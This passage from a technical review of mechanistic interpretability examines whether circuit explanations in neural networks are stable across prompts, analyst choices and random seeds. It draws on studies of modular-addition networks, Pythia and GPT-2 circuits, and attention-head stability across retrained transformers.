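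Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. They note two possible causes of instability. The estimates may be noisy, in which case more prompts or a better algorithm would help. Alternatively, several circuits may meet the criteria equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out.

### Counting every explanation

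Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

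They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and required every neuron's activity to match its gate. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that either is true. For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each candidate location by patching in its activity from another input and checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 locations that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so by this test the same network implements both.

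The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

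These results depend on how strict the criteria are. The circuit search required only that a circuit produce the right answers on its own. In the example with two interchangeable edges, either edge alone meets that criterion, as does the pair, but only the pair would meet a completeness requirement. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria, which also account for what an explanation leaves out, may help. They doubt that favoring simpler explanations would help, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it has one more node than another.

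They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If the purpose of a circuit is to predict or control a model, several different circuits may work equally well. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs learns little from a method that confirms two different algorithms.

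### One task, 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale asks what this would mean for regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. If a company included a circuit in that documentation, a second competent analyst should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

Mahale listed defensible options, all taken from published software, for seven choices: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the prompt corruption method, the evaluation metric, the rule for circuit size, the prompt template and the random seed. He fixed the analysis plan in advance by pre-registering it, then applied it to GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.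 A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves.

The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the probability that two of them lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, reached by 41.1% of specifications, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, reached by 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers.

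Mahale proposes calling a statement "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if at least a proportion $1-\alpha$ of the specifications lead to it. Even the loosest tolerance he considered, 0.20, requires 80% of the specifications to do so.

Agreeing on one choice in advance wouldn't solve the problem. Requiring everyone to use the same metric lowered the flip rate by 0.138, to 0.594. No other single choice lowered it by more than about 0.03. Fixing the seed, which selects the prompts for the analysis, lowered it by only 0.0009. Fixing the prompts therefore barely helps while everything else still varies, but different prompts could still give different circuits.

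Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The size rule produced circuits of between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 60% of them had either 10 or 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%. The sizes Mahale reports imply that in 47% of pairs, the overlap could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the analyses found different mechanisms.

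Among circuits of the same size, the overall flip rate fell to 27.5% for discovered circuits, compared with 42.3% for random ones. But between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent, because a random circuit that large touches nearly every component and so almost always produces the same statement.

This exposes a weakness in the filability criterion. At 10,000 edges, all 2,067 discovered circuits led to a single statement, which would make it filable at any tolerance, but random circuits of that size also all lead to a single statement. A filing would need to show both that its statement recurs often enough to meet the tolerance and that it recurs more often than it would by chance.

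Mahale also tested whether the circuits were functionally equivalent despite their different edges. Two circuits agreed on average about 60% of the time on whether the model's answer to a prompt would be right or wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Agreement between two circuits was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits got similar numbers of prompts right, but not the same prompts.

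The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving specifications used the same metric. Mahale has pre-registered a smaller repeat on Pythia 160M.

### Different edges, similar performance

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task was copying. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model has to predict "D". They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each model and condition, for a total of 75 runs.

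The circuits differed considerably. Average overlap between circuits from the same condition ranged from 0.39 in the largest model to 0.80 in the smallest, and circuits from different conditions overlapped only slightly less. A researcher who extracted one circuit for common words and one for rare words might have concluded that the model handles them differently.

The circuits' performance did not support that conclusion. A circuit from one sample was almost exactly as accurate on the prompts of another sample from the same condition, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Edges that appeared in only one condition were useful in all five. Adding these edges to the ones that all five conditions shared improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition the edges came from.

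By themselves, the edges present in all five conditions achieved only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The example with two interchangeable edges suggests that if ACDC keeps a different one in different runs, neither is among the edges shared by all runs, and the circuit made from those shared edges fails.

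A common way of evaluating circuits can make an incomplete one look almost perfect. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the algorithm rejected. With this method, accuracy for the edges shared by all five conditions was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when the researchers kept only the selected edges.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed in six models that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs, and the tests detected this difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an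 overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

### Interchangeable or unrelated?

| | *Explanation Multiplicity* | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and main task | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Five Pythia models, copying |
| What varied | Objective, ablation, corruption, metric, size rule, prompts | Mainly word frequency and sample of prompts |
| Accuracy of circuits | From 0.51 at the smallest sizes to 0.95 at the largest | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70M parameters |
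| Test of function | Do two circuits succeed on the same prompts? | Does a circuit work on other conditions' prompts? |
| Result | Hardly more agreement than chance | Nearly equal accuracy |

In their main analysis, Bayat Makou and colleagues used one algorithm, one type of ablation and one threshold for each model. They repeated parts of it with EAP and EAP-IG, with zero and average ablation, and with neighbouring thresholds, and reached the same conclusion. But these checks tested how well circuits or edges transferred between conditions, whereas Mahale compared the circuits that different settings produced. Replacing a signal with zero can damage a model differently than replacing it with an average, so circuits chosen under the two methods may fail for different reasons.

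Mahale also included many circuits that barely worked. If the score compares only the two names, an accuracy of 0.51 is no better than guessing, and circuits at that level can't agree more than chance would predict. But kappa never exceeded 0.047 at any circuit size, so poor circuits can't fully explain the low agreement.

The tests of function also differ, and the results may be compatible. If two circuits each get 90% of prompts right but their errors are unrelated, they are interchangeable when judged by accuracy, even though their kappa is about zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts and average accuracies were between 0.88 and 0.96. Circuits this accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were independent, so the raw agreement is no evidence that they fail on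 the same prompts.

Neither test shows whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Circuits that are accurate on each other's prompts can both do the task, but they could do it through different copying mechanisms. The control experiment doesn't address this, because its two rules gave different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one rule was bound to fail on the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues have other evidence of a shared mechanism. The edges that all conditions shared included most of the heads known to carry out copying. Replacing the model's activations for rare words with those for common words, or the reverse, also changed its prediction as expected at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

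A low kappa is also ambiguous, because the few mistakes an accurate circuit makes may come from the damage ablation does outside the circuit rather than from the mechanism inside it.

A study could decide between the two accounts by running Mahale's range of settings on both tasks, in the same models, and keeping only accurate circuits of similar size. It would test them all on the same prompts, with the same ablation, and compare how strongly they favour the correct answer, which is more informative than whether each answer is right. If circuits found by one algorithm with fixed settings agreed well beyond chance, and agreement fell as the settings changed, analysts' choices would explain the conflict. If even the circuits found with fixed settings disagreed, there would be real differences between them that their equal accuracy did not show.

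Researchers would also need to intervene on the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether a model has several independent pathways or ACDC merely describes one redundant mechanism in different ways. Removing the edges unique to each of two circuits, first separately and then together, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the behaviour survives each separate removal but not the combined one, the model has alternative routes.

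### Stable averages from less stable edges

For some purposes the exact edges may not matter. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits of SAE latents to change a model's behaviour, such as making its text less toxic. The method links latents in successive layers that are active on the same prompts and have similar directions, and keeps the links that are more common when the prompts involve the target behaviour. It then averages the directions of the linked latents at each layer to get a steering vector.

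They repeated this in Gemma 2 2B with two random samples of example prompts:

| Target behaviour | Overlap of edges | Overlap of latents | Cosine between steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The vectors also changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the stability to averaging, which is insensitive to exactly which edges enter the circuit. This explanation is plausible for toxicity. If the latents' directions were all at right angles to each other, the cosine between two averages would equal the proportion of latents they share, which is about 0.93 for toxic text. For agreement with the user, the cosine would be about 0.77, well below the observed 0.97. The latents that differed between samples for this behaviour therefore probably pointed in similar directions,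 much as unstable SAE latents can occupy the same subspace.

This result is a favourable case and comes from two samples in one model. When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the original examples of agreement with the user but redrew the comparison prompts, the cosine similarity with the original vectors fell to 0.45 and the effect on behaviour fell to a fifth of its original size. They also inferred the links in their circuits from correlated activity and similar directions, without intervening on each link, so these are circuits in a looser sense than those found by EAP or ACDC.

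### Keeping the edges that recur

Many edges appear in some runs but not others, so one remedy is to run the analysis several times and keep the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and choosing edges by majority vote. Two other methods set a stricter standard.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, deals with the cutoff. The method starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. It prunes this graph under $B$ different combinations of thresholds for nodes and edges, and gives each edge the score

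$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{B}.$$

The consensus circuit contains only edges with a score of 1. If the threshold combinations are nested, so that every pruned graph contains the next smaller one, the consensus is just the smallest graph and the other settings contribute nothing. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three nested combinations in Gemma 2 2B. To avoid this, Parekh paired strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds and the reverse. With nine such combinations, the consensus matched a single pruned graph on only 8 of 50 prompts.

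The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the union of all the pruned graphs and retained about 81% of the total estimated influence in Gemma. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer into the circuit's nodes. This shifted the output towards that answer 57% as much as copying them into every node in the union did, while copying them into random nodes shifted it 20% as much.

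Parekh states that the score has no formal guarantee and applies only to the chosen thresholds. All the pruned graphs come from the same attribution graph, so an error in that graph can survive pruning at every threshold. A later version of *CIRCUS* adds a proof that circuits are less faithful when they retain less influence. The proof can help identify bad circuits, but the consensus still doesn't cover other ways of building the graph.

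*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about the choice of examples. The method runs a discovery algorithm 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ before each run. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a proportion $\tau$ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. It stays out if it is absent from more than that proportion. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component also stays out.

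The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone changes $r$ of the examples. In a proportion $p_{\text{del}}^r$ of the runs, the method happens to delete all the changed examples, so the change makes no difference. The component's frequency can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. If it started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) \ge 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}.$$

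With the default settings for image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing only one example. It holds with 99.9% confidence. Covering 59 changes at the same $\tau$ would require deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

The circuits were also smaller. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, whereas EAP-IG alone needed 30%. This suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary. But Anani and colleagues guarantee only that a decision will survive small changes to the examples, so an algorithm that makes the same mistake on every subset would also pass.

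*Certified Circuits* covers changes to the examples and *CIRCUS* covers changes to the cutoff. In Mahale's experiment, fixing the metric lowered the flip rate by 0.138, while fixing either the prompts or the size rule lowered it by less than 0.03. Extending these methods to keep only the edges that recur under every metric could remove edges that matter, because metrics can disagree without either being wrong. In the example with two interchangeable edges, either edge alone gives the full score, so removing just one does no damage. A rule that required each edge to pass both tests would discard both edges, although the output depends on having at least one of them.

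## Do separately trained models learn the same mechanisms?

Retraining a model produces a different network, so two analyses may disagree because of the networks rather than the method. These causes are hard to separate in a language model, because nobody knows the correct account of how it works. Researchers therefore study small tasks for which they can work out almost everything a network does. The best studied is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

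### Adding with angles

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this task. To add $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, the network turns them into the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the angles and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. On a clock face with $k = 1$, the numbers 10 and 3 become 300° and 90°. Their sum, 390°, points in the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

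With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For example, modulo 59 with $k = 17$, an answer that is 7 too high scores 0.99, and the correct answer scores 1. With $k = 3$, the same wrong answer scores −0.62. If the network adds the scores for both frequencies, the wrong answer gets 0.38 and the right one gets 2. Networks usually combine a few frequencies.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other things that can be combined, such as shuffles. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and one rearrangement followed by another always amounts to a third. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Given two rearrangements $a$ and $b$, the networks had to name the combined one, $ab$. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that they do it in three steps:

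1. Assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements.
2. Multiply the matrices for the two inputs, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$. This is highest when $c = ab$.

In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to adding angles.

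The researchers trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks differed in which ones they learned. For five cards there are six sets, apart from a trivial one. The simplest assigns +1 to rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned this set and one set of 4 × 4 matrices. Some learned other sets or a larger number of them, and none learned the set of 6 × 6 matrices. Simplicity didn't fully explain the pattern, because networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another 4 × 4 set that performs better for a given total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues saw this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

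Later theoretical work helps explain the variation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron in a trained network learned one frequency, and the frequencies were about equally common across neurons. A given neuron's frequency can therefore depend on the seed even if the overall distribution is predictable.

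The shared algorithm is in dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that a later team led by Dashiell Stander trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. In Stander's account, the networks rely on sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move the top card to the bottom. Chughtai and colleagues' account had passed the same checks in network after network, but applying those checks to more seeds would not have revealed that another account also fitted.

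### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a different way to do modular addition. They called Nanda's method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

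The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, which makes its direction harder to read. The score for each answer becomes

$$\big|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that numbers opposite at one frequency are not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one frequency, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three frequencies.

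Distance irrelevance, a measure for telling the methods apart automatically, is how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for a pizza network, because the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for a transformer with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. The clock method requires multiplying the inputs, which ordinary attention can do, whereas the pizza method requires only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily.

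Zhong and colleagues saw sharp transitions between the methods as they varied attention strength and network width. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Even weak universality seemed to fail on one of the simplest tasks.

### One algorithm after all?

Two teams with some members in common have since argued that the difference is superficial. McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract algorithm that covers both methods. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of nearly tied candidates, such as the correct answer and the one 7 above it in the earlier example, and several frequencies together leave only one.

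McCracken and colleagues prove that the necessary number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

The highest possible score is $m$. Modulo 59, five frequencies are therefore enough to give a lead of a tenth of that score with 90% probability. This is consistent with earlier studies, which found three to seven frequencies in networks that learn their own encoding of the numbers. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed encoding instead learn all 29 available frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

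They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. Programmers can implement that search with different data structures. But a more abstract description fits more kinds of network, as Sun and Toneva's bound implies, so finding that it fits another network is less informative.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more concrete claim. In the architectures they studied, the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

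$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal, the inputs to all neurons with the same frequency together trace out a disc, as in the pizza. If the shifts are independent, they trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neurons of this kind cannot produce the clock's circle, because $\cos(x+y)$ contains products of terms in $x$ and $y$ and the formula has only sums.

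They then examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation among these neurons, which formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the distribution of shifts in transformers with ordinary attention was about 0.02 from that in transformers with constant attention, while the distance between constant-attention transformers and simple MLPs that add the two encodings was about 0.1.

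This is good evidence that both kinds of transformer begin in the same way. It is less clear that they use the same algorithm throughout, because Zhong and colleagues measured a real difference in the outputs, and networks could start from the same disc but extract the answer differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count networks with a torus as having the same universal structure, arguing that the disc is a projection of the torus. But that projection loses the separation between $a$ and $b$ that the torus preserves, leaving only a sum.

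Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. They trained networks on addition modulo 31, and every rule that led a network to generalise after a period of memorisation produced the same periodic computation. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 throughout, so none of the networks were pizzas by Zhong's measure. This is compatible with the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found a torus and little dependence on $a - b$ in networks that, like these, received the two numbers side by side.

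The number of neurons involved varied much more. Sager and colleagues calculated an effective count, which equals the width of the layer if all neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and falls as a few neurons come to dominate. The count was about 154 out of 256 with a standard learning rule, and rose to 254 when they rescaled the training signal to be equally large for every neuron. It changed little between seeds, so a researcher who retrained the network only with the standard rule might have wrongly concluded that the task needed a circuit of that size.

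Even with the same learning rule, networks trained from different seeds had outputs with a correlation of only 0.45. A formula based on the periodic algorithm explained 57% of the variance in the outputs, yet it classified every unseen pair correctly by itself. The part of the outputs that the formula did not explain had a correlation of 0.24 between seeds. The networks apparently share the computation that produces the right answer, but the rest of their activity is largely specific to each network.

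### Neurons in retrained language models

Retrained language models also differ in their predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds throughout training. The predictions converged early on, then diverged sharply and, in all but the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. The models agreed more on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". Some differences in mechanism are therefore to be expected, especially in small models and for rare words.

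An early result suggested that very few individual neurons recur across seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation and belonged to a small number of families. Some switched attention heads off, and others made the model more or less certain about the next token.

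*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training in five models. They appeared early, their number grew steadily, and more than 80% were still universal at the next stage examined. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, so they are not just a by-product of training.

The models could have more than 1% to 5% of their features in common. If a feature is a direction across many neurons, two networks can share it without sharing a single neuron, as groups of units in Li and colleagues' image classifiers shared a subspace without matching one to one.

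### The same steps, carried out by different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They covered four tasks, including the Mary and John task and one in which the model must complete a sentence with a later year. At each of 154 checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

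The components that earlier studies had identified in GPT-2 formed at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. If "A B" has occurred before and "A" appears again, these heads promote "B". Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the Mary and John task.

The particular attention heads kept changing after that, and some gradually lost their function while the model's performance held up. Larger models also had larger circuits. But Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same over time and tended to be similar across scales. They concluded that circuit analyses of small models can be informative about larger ones.

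Three features of the study limit this conclusion. It used one training run per model size, so it tested scale and training time but not the seed. The researchers identified heads using scores designed for known types, which made them more likely to find a familiar algorithm than an unfamiliar one. Each Mary and John circuit came from only 70 sentences. Méloux and colleagues later showed that a new sample of prompts can change the circuit found in the same model, so some of the turnover may come from the method.

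Changing the model family made a clearer difference. Both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models have copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of a name that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance on the Mary and John task by suppressing the correct name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. A researcher who compared only the types of heads would miss this reversal.

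### When and where a mechanism forms

Trott's five kinds of correspondence make such comparisons more precise. Each supports a different claim about two models:

| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that copy the correct name |
| Position | These heads are about halfway through both models |
| Development | They form after about 2 billion tokens in both |
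| Relation | They receive information from the same type of earlier head |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

Induction heads correspond across models in the first four ways. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no study that had tested them for the fifth.

Trott tested the timing and position of a simpler component, heads that attend to the preceding token. The study covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head's score was the average share of attention that each token after the first gives to the one before it, so a head that attends only to the preceding token scores 1.

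The highest score in each model rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same model size, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

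The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, the highest scores tended to occur in middle layers, but only loosely.

The correlations make the timing result look somewhat more precise than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, and each checkpoint around the rise came twice as far into training as the one before. A mechanism that formed after 2 billion tokens in one seed and 20 billion in another would still have stood out. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene to find out what they do.

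*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that attention heads that may help resolve ambiguous words appeared at similar points in training in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the heads of four retrained models respond to different kinds of token. The maps were very similar in their large-scale structure, but they differed in details that the study could not explain.

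### A thousand retrained transformers

The largest test of individual heads is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of these were small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. They trained each of these with 50 seeds. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 5 seeds each.

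To score a head $h$ in one model, they compared its attention pattern with those of all heads $g$ in the same layer of another model. An attention pattern is a table that shows how much each token attends to each earlier one, so it doesn't depend on the order of neurons or the rotation of the residual stream. They averaged the cosine between the two patterns over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, took the best match, and averaged the result over the other $N - 1$ models:

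$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(A_h^{(m)}(p),\, A_g^{(n)}(p)\big).$$

A head scores 1 if every other seed has a head in the same layer with an identical pattern.

In an 8-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the last layer. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, but matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out across layers.

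The choice of optimiser substantially affected stability. Using AdamW instead of Adam clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all models without them, but hardly changed the quality of the models' predictions. The two optimisers differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Bali and colleagues suspect that heads become less stable when the weights grow unchecked. In all 18 architectures with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights (which help to determine what a head attends to) were less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. As in Sager and colleagues' experiments, details of training that barely affect performance can change what a researcher finds inside the model.

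What a score of 0.70 means is harder to say, because the study doesn't report how high unrelated heads would score. Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far and another that always attends to the first token. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to greater variability in how tokens interact. But the score for these two heads also falls by more than half, though neither has changed its behaviour. At least part of the decline may therefore come from the measure.

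The dip in the middle layers has a similar problem. Bali and colleagues also found that, within a single model, heads in early and late layers resembled their neighbours, while those in middle layers were more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer are alike, almost any head in another seed's version of that layer will be a good match, whereas a distinctive head has only one plausible counterpart. Some of the difference between layers would therefore arise even if seeds reproduced the heads in every layer equally well. Subtracting each head's similarity to its second-best match, or to other heads in the same model, from its best-match score would help show how much of the dip remains.

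Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads in deeper layers matter more than others in the same layer. They set each head's output to zero, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this damage with stability within each layer. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, meaning that removing less stable heads did more damage. If this is true, the most important heads would be the hardest to find again. But the evidence is thin. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and Bali and colleagues describe theirs as "small and somewhat noisy". Zeroing a head can also cause damage unrelated to its function, as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

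The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every architecture, and the choice of optimiser didn't greatly affect it. This could explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs. But the researchers measured the residual stream with CKA, which isn't on the same scale as a cosine between attention patterns. The result is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to the same total, but the size of the difference in stability is uncertain.

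### The level at which mechanisms recur

| Level of description | Evidence | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Periodic computation in modular addition; similar circuits across Pythia sizes | Strong within a model family, less clear between families |
| Time of formation | Preceding-token heads in 36 Pythia models; name movers across scales | Strong |
| Layer | Preceding-token heads; best matches for heads in retrained models | Moderate |
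| Individual head | Attention patterns in 1,210 transformers | Strong in early layers, weaker in the middle |
| Individual neuron | Five GPT-2 seeds | Weak |

The most abstract descriptions of a mechanism recur most consistently across separately trained models, partly because they are easier to satisfy. For example, "the model finds the names and suppresses the repeated one" doesn't specify which heads do this, how many there are or which layers they are in, so a retrained model has fewer ways to violate it. Abstraction isn't the whole explanation, because the time during training at which a mechanism forms is a specific quantity, yet it recurs much more consistently than the mechanism's layer.

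A claim about an algorithm is informative only if a network could do the task well without fitting it. Modular addition offers such a contrast, since networks that receive the two numbers side by side form a torus, while those that add them form a disc. Sun and Toneva found one in the Mary and John task, where the scores between GPT-2 and Pythia were low. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm is similar across scales, but this finding would be stronger with a comparable contrast, such as a model that performs the task well without name movers.

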